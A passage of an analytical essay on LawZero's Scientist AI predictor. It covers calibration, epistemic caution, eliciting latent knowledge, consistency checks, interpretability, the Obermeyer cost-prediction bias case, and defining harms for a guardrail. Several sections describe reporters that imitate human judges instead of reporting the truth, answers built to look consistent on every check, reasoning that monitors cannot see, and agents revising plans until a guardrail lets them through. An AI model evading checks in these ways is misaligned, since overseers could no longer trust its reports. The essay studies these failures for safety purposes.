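where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. To best-respond to a forecast is to choose whatever would be best if the forecast were exactly right. With calibrated forecasts, as Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023) explain in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, no other way of turning forecasts into actions has a higher average payoff. This holds whatever the user values, so the ministry, a hospital and an insurer could all rely on the same numbers.

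Economists and computer scientists often put the point in terms of regret. External regret is how much better someone would have done by taking one fixed action throughout. Swap regret is more demanding, since it allows a separate correction for each action, such as "every time we closed a school, we should have left it open". Over T decisions, the swap regret for a replacement rule φ is

(1/T) Σ [u(φ(a_t), y_t) − u(a_t, y_t)],

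where a_t is the action taken at decision t, y_t is the outcome and u is the user's utility. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1997 that people who best-respond to calibrated forecasts have no swap regret, a result that Roth and Shi (2024) build on in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*. The converse also holds. According to Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, forecasts are calibrated if and only if nobody who best-responds to them has swap regret, whatever decision they face.

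This kind of trust is attractive to the officials because they don't have to follow the predictor's reasoning, only to know that they can take its probabilities at face value. However, the guarantee covers an average over many decisions, and the ministry chooses a winter plan once a year.

### Calibration for a particular choice

Full calibration is hard to achieve when there are many possible outcomes. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) considers clinics that buy a system for predicting skin diseases from photographs. The system is fully calibrated if, among all patients given the same set of probabilities, each disease occurs as often as predicted. The number of cases needed to achieve this grows exponentially with the number of diseases.

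A clinic that only chooses between a few treatments doesn't need so much. Zhao and colleagues propose decision calibration, which requires the loss a user would calculate from the forecasts to equal, on average, the loss the user actually suffers. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) says more simply that the forecasts must be unbiased among the cases in which they lead to the same action. The emergency-ward forecasts fail this requirement because they average 73 per cent when they lead the ministry to open the ward, but only 67 per cent of those winters are severe.

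Decision calibration guarantees that users who choose the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecasts will do at least as well as they would with a rule designed for any other loss the guarantee covers. It also lets them calculate in advance how much they will lose on average, which matters to a ministry that has to budget for failures, especially if it will learn the outcomes late or never.

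Assurances that a predictor's probabilities are safe to act on apply only to particular users. Suppose half of a predictor's forecasts are 70 per cent but come true 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are 90 per cent but come true 70 per cent of the time. The forecasts average 80 per cent, and 80 per cent of them come true. A ministry that acts on anything above 55 per cent acts on all of them, and is right to do so because both groups come true more often than that. A ministry that acts only above 80 per cent makes the wrong choice every time, because it acts on the forecasts that come true 70 per cent of the time and ignores those that come true 90 per cent of the time.

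Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) strengthen the case for decision calibration in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*. They prove that a user who knows only that the forecasts have this property, and who wants the best worst-case result consistent with it, should still choose the action that would be best if the forecasts were correct. Decision calibration has also helped in practice. Zhao and colleagues recalibrated neural networks on skin-lesion photographs and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and the resulting decisions improved.

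Later work extends these guarantees to more people. Noarov and colleagues give an algorithm that serves many known users at once, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. Roth and Shi drop the requirement that the forecaster know what the users value. When a forecast is a single number, their method reduces average swap regret over T rounds in proportion to 1/√T, faster than any method can achieve full calibration against an adversary. For forecasts of more than two numbers, their result requires a limit on how many actions each user has and assumes that small changes in a forecast cause only small changes in behaviour.

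It is less clear that LawZero could use these later methods, because they adjust each new forecast based on how earlier ones turned out. Under consequence-invariant training, developers may not select a predictor by its errors after release. Recalibrating on a fixed dataset, as Zhao and colleagues do, seems easier to reconcile with that rule.

### Calibrated and of little use

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell the ministry almost nothing. Suppose 10 of the country's 100 districts have a serious outbreak each winter. A forecaster who gives every district a 10 per cent chance is calibrated, because 10 per cent of them do have one. If the ministry has ten mobile teams, these forecasts give it no better way to assign them than a lottery, which on average would send one team to a district with an outbreak.

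Another forecaster gives ten districts a 70 per cent chance of an outbreak, and seven of them have one. The other 90 get about 3 per cent, and three have outbreaks. This forecaster is calibrated too, but now seven teams are in the right place. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) states the general point that calibration is strictly weaker than giving the best probability the available information allows.

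The no-regret guarantee also covers the first forecaster, because it compares only decisions based on the forecast. A doctor who can see that the wards in her district are full has information that the 10 per cent forecast leaves out, and she would be foolish to let that forecast settle her choice. With LawZero's design, she could include the state of the wards in the context of her query. Any improvement in the answer would depend on the predictor's accuracy, which calibration alone does not establish.

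### A good record that hides a failure

Calibration over a whole record can also hide errors in the small part that matters most. Suppose the ministry has received 10,000 forecasts at 95 per cent. Of these, 9,900 concern routine matters, such as whether a delivery will arrive on time, and they are calibrated, so 9,405 come true. The other 100 concern high-stakes matters, such as whether a batch of vaccine is safe, and only 60 come true. Altogether 9,465 forecasts come true, or 94.65 per cent.

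We would expect a calibrated forecaster to get 9,500 right. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 22, so the shortfall of 35 is only 1.6 standard deviations. A calibrated forecaster would miss by at least that much about one time in nine, so an auditor who looked only at the overall rate would have no good reason to complain.

The ministry could lose far more than it planned for. Suppose a routine failure counts as a loss of 1 and a high-stakes failure as a loss of 1,000. The ministry would have planned for 495 routine failures and 5 high-stakes ones, a total loss of 5,495. If it instead has 40 high-stakes failures along with the 495 routine ones, the total is 40,495, more than seven times as much, although the overall failure rate has risen by only about a third of a percentage point.

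Decision calibration does not necessarily catch this. If the ministry goes ahead on every forecast of 95 per cent, all 10,000 cases lead to the same action, and among them the forecasts are almost unbiased. Zhao and colleagues assume that the loss depends only on the outcome and the action, which is false here. The method of Noarov and colleagues can also require forecasts to be unbiased within chosen groups, so somebody could add "high-stakes" as a group, but only if they thought of it beforehand.

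The failure is obvious once someone sorts the record by stakes, because a calibrated forecaster would get 95 of the 100 right, give or take about 2. But the ministry may wait years to learn whether a batch was safe. If it knew the outcomes of only three high-stakes forecasts, and two had come true, the failure would be hard to detect, because a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about one time in seven.

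Bairaktari and colleagues prove a further limit on what a record can show. If every forecast is a slightly different number, each number occurs only once, and in hindsight one can always find a rule that would have made the right choice each time. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster then seems to leave its users with a lot of regret, however long the record. No measure of calibration error can both bound the regret of people who act on the exact forecasts and reliably shrink to zero as a calibrated forecaster's record grows. Bairaktari and colleagues recommend that users round the forecasts before acting on them, so that each group has enough cases to compare the forecasts with the outcomes. This is sensible advice for the ministry, but it would not have exposed the 100 bad forecasts, which were already in the same group as the good ones.

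### Epistemic caution

The safety case for the Scientist AI includes a guarantee against overconfidence, which Bengio and colleagues call epistemic caution. They choose a level ρ between 0 and 1 and count a failure in either of two situations:

- the predictor's answer is above 1 − ρ/2 while the exact posterior is below 1 − ρ
- the predictor's answer is below ρ/2 while the exact posterior is above ρ.

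A predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of failures among the queries people actually ask it goes to zero as training continues. With ρ = 0.2, for example, an answer of 0.95 is a failure if the posterior is 0.6.

A failure can occur only if the predictor's answer differs from the posterior by more than ρ/2, and Bengio and colleagues assume that such gaps become rare among the queries with enough training. The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on that assumption. They also acknowledge that it applies to the distribution of queries as a whole, so after any finite amount of training the predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries.

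The 100 bad forecasts could be exactly those queries. If the posterior for each of them was about 0.6, the failure rate is 1 per cent, which satisfies a guarantee that the predictor fails on at most 1 per cent of queries. The definition counts every query equally, regardless of what depends on it. The failure rate also depends on which queries people ask, so a low rate in ordinary winters is weaker evidence of how the predictor would perform in a pandemic, when the ministry would ask different questions.

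If the data had instead contained no sign of the danger, as with the rare heart condition, the posterior itself would have been 0.95, and none of the 100 would count as a failure of epistemic caution. The definition also doesn't cover a predictor whose answers leave out something it represents internally, or the overestimates that result when the staff pick the plans that look best.

Bengio and colleagues suggest being more conservative where safety is at stake, for example by using wider intervals around the predictor's answers. A small margin would not have been enough here, since taking five points off 95 per cent leaves 90, still far above 60. The ministry needs to judge how wrong this kind of forecast could be, and whether an error that large would change its decision.

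Kiyani and colleagues propose a rule that uses a forecast to limit what the truth could be, then chooses the action with the best worst case within that limit. The rule is to act on the forecast as it stands if it is guaranteed to be fully calibrated, and to ignore it if there is no guarantee. In their experiments on two datasets, the rule did better than acting on the forecast as it stands when conditions changed after training, and only slightly worse when they didn't.

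Suppose a ministry gains 1 by releasing a safe batch of vaccine and loses 9 by releasing an unsafe one, so that release is worthwhile only if the batch is more than 90 per cent likely to be safe. At 95 per cent, the ministry would gain 0.5 on average by releasing it, and at 60 per cent it would lose 3. If the officials cannot rule out 60 per cent for forecasts of this kind, a cautious ministry will hold the batch until someone has tested it. If the ministry lost only 1 by releasing an unsafe batch, release would be worthwhile at either probability, and the officials could act on the forecast without settling which probability was right.

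## How can people check answers they could not have worked out themselves?

The ministry can hold back a doubtful batch of vaccine because someone can test it. There is no such test for the answers to many of the questions officials most want to ask.

Suppose officials ask whether a manufacturer's new vaccine will cause heart disease thirty years from now. They will have retired before anyone finds out. They might also ask whether the manufacturer meant to hide side effects when it dropped some patients from its trial, and perhaps no document will ever settle that. Bengio and colleagues class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so people can generally only infer their probability. Once the officials have adopted plan A, they also cannot learn how many people would have died under plan B. The guardrail's estimates have the same problem, because they compare releasing an answer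 with withholding it, and only one of these happens.

A predictor's accuracy on questions whose answers are now known is some evidence that its other answers are accurate too. Distant outcomes often have early signs. If the theory behind a thirty-year forecast of heart disease also predicts raised blood pressure after two years, the officials can check blood pressure then. But the predictor could be right about blood pressure and wrong about heart disease, and the error would not show in its record for decades.

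Bengio and colleagues make such questions more definite by asking about probabilities. Perhaps no observation can settle whether the manufacturer meant to hide something, but "the posterior probability that it did is below 0.2" is a mathematical claim, and the prior and the data determine whether it is true. The predictor's answer can therefore be correct or incorrect. This doesn't give the officials a way to check the answer, because they cannot calculate the posterior either, and even an exact posterior could be wrong about the manufacturer's intent.

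### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the best-known version of this problem, in which a vault protects a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions by the vault's machinery. A search procedure tries many sequences, and the vault carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. Most of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a robber, while another might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the videos could look identical.

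The predictor can forecast what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it only if its computation somehow reflects the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. They don't define knowledge formally and rely on clear cases, in which a fact affects the computation and helps make the forecast correct. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the system to report such facts.

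An obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in words. People train it on simple scenes in which they are sure what happened. Unfortunately, two very different reporters would get a perfect score:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and reports that.

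The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people can tell what happened. But if a theft leaves no trace on camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the training labels contain mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces them.

The ministry might train a reporter on experts' judgments of past vaccines. When officials ask about heart disease, the reporter could give the probability that a panel of cardiologists would settle on after reading the trial. The ministry could have got this sensible-sounding answer by asking the cardiologists. The answer would be least useful where the predictor had picked up something they missed.

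### Why better labels may not be enough

Christiano and colleagues test remedies in a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who looks for a case where it fails.

The builder might have someone secretly tamper with the vault and then label the scene, so that the labels include things an observer would overlook. The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate a more thorough observer, one who checks for every trick a human could invent but still misses tricks based on physics that no human knows. If the builder uses AI assistants to teach people the physics, the breaker points out that finding knowledge in a form people can understand may take far more computing power than training a predictor to use it. The builder might also penalise complicated reporters, because a reporter that simulates a human has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. If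 the predictor is large enough, though, translating its knowledge could be more complicated still.

These are worst-case arguments, in which one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a method, so a rejected method might still work in practice. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the worry into a theorem. They separate truthfulness, which is stating what is the case, from honesty, which is reporting one's own best guess. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if

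Pr_A(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | what the system observes) for every alternative ŷ,

where Pr_A stands for the system's own probabilities. In suitable environments, a capable enough system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to get honest ones.

An evaluator can reward only what it believes to be true. If it makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern a system can learn, every system that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator. If it makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator if the method cannot prefer one optimal system to another. This second result does not establish how likely that outcome is, and methods that use more than the system's behaviour might avoid it.

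Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both that paper and LawZero's safety case, so this is hardly criticism from a rival group. It matters for the ministry because a human simulator can give false answers without a goal or a motive to deceive. Removing the predictor's goals therefore doesn't prevent this kind of false answer, though it does remove one other reason for them.

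### The Scientist AI reply

LawZero's design is meant to separate truth from opinion before training. For example, if a manufacturer claims on its website that its new vaccine does not affect the heart, the dataset records only that the manufacturer made the claim.

Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the dataset as plain facts. The predictor can still judge other claims in the dataset to be almost certainly false. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society's website, which states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards.

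By itself, this would train the predictor mostly to model what people say and very little to judge whether they are right. The design therefore adds a separate variable for the truth of each reported claim. To explain the manufacturer's statement, the predictor has to account for the possibility that the vaccine is harmless to the heart, along with other explanations, such as the manufacturer's wish to sell it. Training therefore makes the predictor assign a probability to the claim as well as to the report.

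The Explainer can then add statements of its own. For the heart question, it might propose "the trial excluded people with heart disease". Suppose the predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.5, and its probability of long-term harm is 0.3 if the trial excluded them and 0.1 if it didn't. The overall probability of long-term harm is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2.

This helps the officials, who cannot check the 0.2 but can ask for the trial's enrolment records. If the records confirm the exclusion, they can add that fact to the context and expect the answer to rise to 0.3.

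Finally, the training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities. If the predictor gave the three probabilities above and then answered 0.05, the mismatch would count as an error. Bengio and colleagues argue that this prevents the Explainer from producing a plausible story unrelated to the answer.

All of this assumes that "the vaccine harms the heart" has its plain meaning inside the network. If the network treated "X is true" as "well-informed people would say X", the problem of the human simulator would return. Bengio and colleagues reply that the plain meaning explains the data more simply. One fact about a vaccine can explain a laboratory result, a doctor's letter and a headline in another language, whereas a theory about what people say has to explain each one separately.

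That is persuasive for facts that leave many independent traces. It is less persuasive for a harm nobody has seen yet, or for a question where all the records come from people with the same blind spot. In those cases, "what experts believe" may explain the data about as well as the truth does.

Bengio and colleagues treat the point as an assumption to test in any working system. They suggest putting the same claim to the predictor as a fact and as somebody's statement, then rewording and translating it to see whether the answers change when they shouldn't. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), a listener asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, and he chose this one. He could not completely rule out that the meanings of the latent variables would drift, and he proposed checking them against the meanings an ordinary language model would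 give. That check should catch large drift, but it seems less likely to catch a shift from "true" to "what people would say", because an ordinary language model learned its meanings from what people wrote.

### Is a predictor that withholds safe enough?

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their reply does not fully solve ELK. The Explainer can propose only statements, and the network may hold information that no statement captures. Similarly, an experienced nurse may be sure that a patient is about to get worse without being able to name what she noticed.

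They argue that their safety guarantees "do not require ELK to be solved in full". A hidden optimiser inside the network would have to appear in the explanations or produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which they treat as rare in their theorem. That argument addresses predictors with dangerous hidden goals, but it doesn't help the officials if a harmless predictor has information it cannot put into words.

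In the 2025 talk, Bengio made a broader claim that applies to them more directly. He argued that if people sort the predictor's answers into "true", "false" and "unknown", they can trust a confident "true" or "false", given enough data and computing power. The system may still sometimes return "unknown" for something it has worked out. For uncertain matters such as future harm, people can instead ask about the range of the posterior probability, as with the manufacturer's intentions. Bengio considers this sufficient for safety, because people can decline to act whenever the answer is uncertain.

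The claim is reasonable for a guardrail on an AI agent, where blocking an action often does little harm. It is harder to accept when someone has to choose between two dangerous options.

Suppose the new vaccine arrives during a severe epidemic. Without it, 3,000 people will die. With it, 1,000 will die if it doesn't damage the heart, and 6,000 will eventually die if it does. Using the vaccine is better as long as the probability of heart damage is below 0.4. The predictor confirms only that the posterior probability is between 0.1 and 0.6, so the officials follow Bengio's advice and don't use the vaccine.

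The predictor did not lie, but caution could have led to more or fewer deaths than the vaccine, depending on what information the network held. If that information would have put the probability at 0.2, the vaccine would have led to 2,000 deaths on average, 1,000 fewer than caution. If it would have put the probability at 0.5, the vaccine would have led to 3,500 deaths on average, 500 more than caution.

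When the predictor answers "unknown", the officials also can't tell whether nobody could answer from the available data or the network contains the answer but did not express it. In the first case, they should decide with what they have or collect more data. In the second, rewording the query might be enough. A confident answer is not always safe either, because a predictor with finite training can still be overconfident on rare queries.

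### Checking answers against each other

People can check some answers without knowing the outcome. For example, fewer than 1,000 deaths cannot be more probable than fewer than 2,000. If a predictor gives the first a higher probability, at least one of its two answers is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using such rules on systems that may outperform the people judging them. They found contradictions in a chess engine's evaluations, in forecasts by the language model GPT-4 and in an AI system's bail decisions. GPT-4 forecast that some sporting records would get worse over time, which a record cannot do. The chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. The chess result is the most encouraging for the ministry, because a person who could never match the engine's play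 can still see that the two evaluations cannot both be right.

Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured how serious a contradiction is by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose the predictor gives a severe winter and a mild winter a 60 per cent chance each, when exactly one of them must happen. A trader could sell it a bet on each for 0.60, with the winning bet paying 1. The trader collects 1.20, pays out 1 and keeps 0.20 whichever winter comes. The forecasts are also less accurate than two forecasts of 50 per cent would be in either winter, because their squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 rather than 0.50.

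One system automatically generated related questions, collected a forecaster's answers and immediately measured how much they contradicted each other. Among the language-model forecasters compared, the more consistent ones tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Consistency can therefore be an early sign of accuracy, which would be valuable for a question that takes thirty years to resolve.

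Consistency would be weaker evidence about the Scientist AI. LawZero plans to train its predictor to remove inconsistencies, so consistency would be a training target as well as a measure, and Goodhart's law applies. The ministry could use kinds of check that played no part in the training, but even a perfect result would leave much unverified.

Take two predictors. The first gives the vaccine a 2 per cent chance of causing heart disease, and the second gives it 40 per cent. Both say that doctors will report a rise in heart disease with probability 0.9 if the vaccine causes it and 0.1 if it doesn't. The rest follows by arithmetic:

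| | First predictor | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The vaccine causes heart disease | 2% | 40% |
| Doctors report a rise | 11.6% | 42% |
| The vaccine causes heart disease, if doctors report a rise | 15.5% | 85.7% |

Each column is consistent, so no trader could make a guaranteed profit from either. But the columns differ by a factor of twenty on the question that matters, and the officials could wait decades for the doctors' report. A human simulator could also pass the consistency check if the imaginary expert it copies has consistent opinions.

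Christiano and colleagues consider a more thorough test, which compares answers across situations. Suppose two scenes in the vault differ only in that the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only when it is obvious is probably a human simulator. The ministry could try something similar with two versions of a trial report, one with a glaring omission and one with the same omission well hidden.

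The breaker answers that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent on every check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They are less sure that it would be easy to carry out. If a reporter had to stay consistent across a vast number of possible comparisons, answering honestly might take the least computation. They call their own argument against this hope "very far from watertight".

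### Looking inside the predictor

Friedl and colleagues' theorem is about training that depends only on behaviour. They suggest that interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, could provide the missing feedback. If people could read what the network had computed about the vaccine, they could compare it with the answer.

Researchers are still some way from doing this reliably. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

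One reason for the change at Anthropic is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This should worry anyone who relies on the Explainer. The Explainer's statements contribute to the answer, so they are tied to it more firmly than a chatbot's written reasoning is. But LawZero's predictor can also answer without the Explainer, and as its direct answers improve, less of its work will appear in words.

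Some newer tools aim only to put parts of a model's internal activity into readable form. Anthropic has trained Claude to turn its own internal activity into text, using a method called natural language autoencoders. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that identifies the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. Lindsey writes that the worry about reasoning that models don't write out makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

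A translator of internal activity is another reporter for the ministry, so officials would again have to ask whether its text describes the computation or merely sounds right. A lens that applies one fixed linear map at each layer is probably less able to produce a plausible but false description, but it also gives less information. Finding the concept "heart disease" in a middle layer would not tell the officials whether the network assigns heart disease a high probability. Friedl and colleagues suggest testing such methods on models in which researchers have hidden some knowledge. Success would be good evidence that a method works, at least for the kinds of knowledge people think to hide. Nobody can yet run these tests on the Scientist AI, and LawZero does not intend to build it from an existing language model, so tools developed for Claude may need substantial changes.

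The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* has the more modest aim of distinguishing a forecast that the diamond will stay in the vault from a forecast that it will only appear to. It proposes detecting when a familiar prediction arises in an unfamiliar way, which doesn't require translating what the network has worked out. For the vaccine, such a detector might flag that the forecast of healthy hearts came from a different internal process than the forecasts for earlier, well-understood vaccines. The officials would then know to investigate that forecast before relying on it, though they would not yet know whether anything was wrong.

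## Who supplies the values when the predictor has none?

Suppose the officials investigate the vaccine forecast and find nothing wrong with it. They can now trust its probability of heart disease, but they still don't know whether to use the vaccine. That depends on how they weigh a death from influenza this winter against a death from heart disease in thirty years, and the predictor has no preference between the two. People have to supply the values at several points, and they may not always notice that they are doing so.

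### The question and the measure of success

One such point comes before the predictor has calculated anything. "Which plan is best?" is not a valid query, so someone at the ministry replaced it with a question about influenza deaths by 30 April. Other replacements were available. Suppose the ministry is comparing three plans, and these invented estimates are all accurate:

| Plan | Deaths prevented | Years of life saved | Deaths prevented in remote villages |
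|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate schoolchildren | 1,000 | 6,000 | 20 |
| Vaccinate pregnant women | 300 | 12,000 | 30 |
| Send mobile clinics to the villages | 250 | 4,000 | 200 |

Vaccinating schoolchildren would prevent more deaths, mostly among their grandparents, who would live about six more years on average. Vaccinating pregnant women would save more years of life, because it protects newborn babies, who have far longer to live. An official who asks only about deaths has in effect chosen to vaccinate schoolchildren, even if writing the query felt like a technical job.

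Fornasiere and colleagues accept a similar point about science in general. They want their predictor to be a disinterested witness, but they don't want human science to imitate it. They argue that human interests rightly shape the questions scientists ask, and they call this partiality "a condition of responsibility". For the ministry, that responsibility falls on whoever writes the queries.

### When a health algorithm predicted cost

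American hospitals have learned how much the choice of measure can matter. Many health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used tools. They had access to its inputs, scores and prediction target, which outsiders can rarely see. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

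Among patients with risk scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

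The software did not use patients' race. The problem was that the health system treated its forecast of each patient's medical costs as a measure of need. The score predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and his colleagues suggest that likely reasons include barriers to getting care, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. An accurate forecast of cost therefore had to understate Black patients' needs, and an auditor who checked only whether the cost forecasts were calibrated for each group would have found little wrong.

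To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new predictors in the same way, one for total cost, one for avoidable cost, and one for the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Each predictor also forecast the other two outcomes reasonably well. Yet Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group for the total-cost predictor and 26.7 per cent for the chronic-conditions predictor.

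The doctors in this study corrected only a little of the problem, so the ministry may not be able to rely on experienced staff to notice and correct a similar one. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the worst predicted health among them would have given 26.9 per cent.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted cost with predicted health. This change of target reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure, or by 84 per cent according to the trade outlet HealthExec.

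Later researchers have looked for ways to catch such problems earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tests a method called AEquity, which compares possible targets and identifies the least biased. It needed only 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines, in the same case, how the choice of inputs affects who gets selected. Inputs might matter because a long journey to the hospital, for example, lowers a patient's costs without making the patient healthier. Including distance as an input can therefore improve the software's predictions of cost while making its predictions of need less accurate.

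Predicting need would still assume that the sickest patients gain most from extra care. A comatose patient on a ventilator is very ill but has little use for help with appointments. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) followed 9,266 adults in Washington State on Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. At first, every clinic ranked patients by predicted risk of needing emergency or hospital care. In September 2024, one group of clinics began ranking them by how much the care programme was likely to reduce that risk. These clinics had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than the clinics that didn't change, and the effect was similar across racial groups.

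That is a large effect, but nobody assigned the clinics at random. Several of the authors work for Waymark, the company that provided the care and funds its programme from savings on hospital use. The new ranking also contains a value judgment, that a benefit counts only if it keeps someone out of hospital. A lonely patient in constant pain who never goes to the emergency department would rank low.

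LawZero's predictor would have no built-in target of this kind, since it would answer questions about either need or cost. Officials could correct the mistake more easily by asking both questions and comparing the lists. The mistake would also be easier to repeat, because any official could ask about cost and receive an accurate answer.

### What counts as harm

The guardrail requires a similar choice, because someone has to specify the harmful event, H, before the guardrail can withhold anything. Bengio and colleagues call this a normative decision that people should make, and they allow H to be stated in ordinary language. In one of their examples, H is that the system has "meaningfully" reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. In another, H is that the system has concentrated economic, computational or political resources in a single actor beyond some threshold. Someone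 still has to decide what "meaningfully" covers and where to set the threshold.

The form of H also matters, because H is a true-or-false statement and the guardrail checks only whether an answer makes it more likely. Suppose the ministry chooses "more than ten people have a severe reaction to the vaccine" as H. Releasing the forecast for plan A would encourage vaccination, which would raise the probability of H from 1 to 1.2 per cent but cut the probability of more than 2,000 influenza deaths from 30 to 15 per cent. The log-odds of H would rise by 0.18, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would withhold the forecast without taking the lower risk of influenza deaths into account.

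The ministry could widen H to cover either event. If the two events are independent, releasing the forecast would then lower the probability of H from about 31 to 16 per cent, and the guardrail would allow it. But a large enough fall in influenza deaths could offset almost any increase in severe reactions. Also, 2,001 deaths and 200,000 deaths would count equally as H. The ministry could define several harmful events, each with its own threshold, but it would then have to decide how much each harm matters relative to the others.

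Writing a complete definition of unacceptable behaviour is probably impossible. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a foolproof definition might have to list every such behaviour, and that the number of these grows exponentially. A vaccination plan with 30 features that can each be present or absent has about a billion possible combinations. They compare the problem to contracts and tax law, where people find ways to obey the wording while defeating the purpose. Even a goal as benign as reducing deadly disease could be met in a terrible way, by ending all life.

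In 2025 they proposed that the guardrail consider every plausible reading of a rule and block any action that probably violates at least one of them. Suppose the rule is "do not mislead the public", and the ministry wants to send out a leaflet that doesn't mention a rare fever. The leaflet has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the rule if only false statements count as misleading, and a 60 per cent chance if omissions count too. A guardrail with a 10 per cent threshold would block the leaflet.

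The 2026 version instead includes uncertainty about meaning in the posterior, which in effect averages the readings. With weights of 0.9 on the first reading and 0.1 on the second, the overall chance of breaking the rule is 6.9 per cent, so the leaflet goes out. The 2025 rule blocks anything that the strictest plausible reading would rule out, whereas averaging allows a common reading to outweigh a rare one. Neither approach is obviously right, and choosing between them is a value judgment that could easily be mistaken for an engineering detail.

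### Does H have to be perfect?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a reason to take seriously Bengio and colleagues' concession that an H able to withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". It sets out conditions under which almost any goal defined by outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent pursuing it is capable enough. The result covers both hand-written goals and goals learned from data. With such a goal, the only way to avoid catastrophe is to limit what the agent can do.

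Bengio and his co-authors reply that H can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. For the predictor, this is a good reply. An agent told to prevent H would search for gaps in the definition, but the predictor has no goal that would lead it to do so.

The reply needs a slight qualification, because their own requirements include giving questions about H a minimum weight in training, so that the guardrail's estimates are accurate where they matter most. Naming a harm therefore also influences what the predictor learns to estimate well. The predictor still has no stake in whether the harm occurs, but if nobody names a harm, there is no guardrail against it and the predictor's estimates of it may also be worse.

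The reply is weaker when something other than the predictor does the searching. LawZero also wants the Scientist AI to check other AI systems, some of which will be agents. An agent that keeps revising a plan until the guardrail accepts it puts H under pressure that an imperfect definition may not withstand. Officials put the same pressure on H, though more slowly, when they reword a query until the guardrail lets the answer through.

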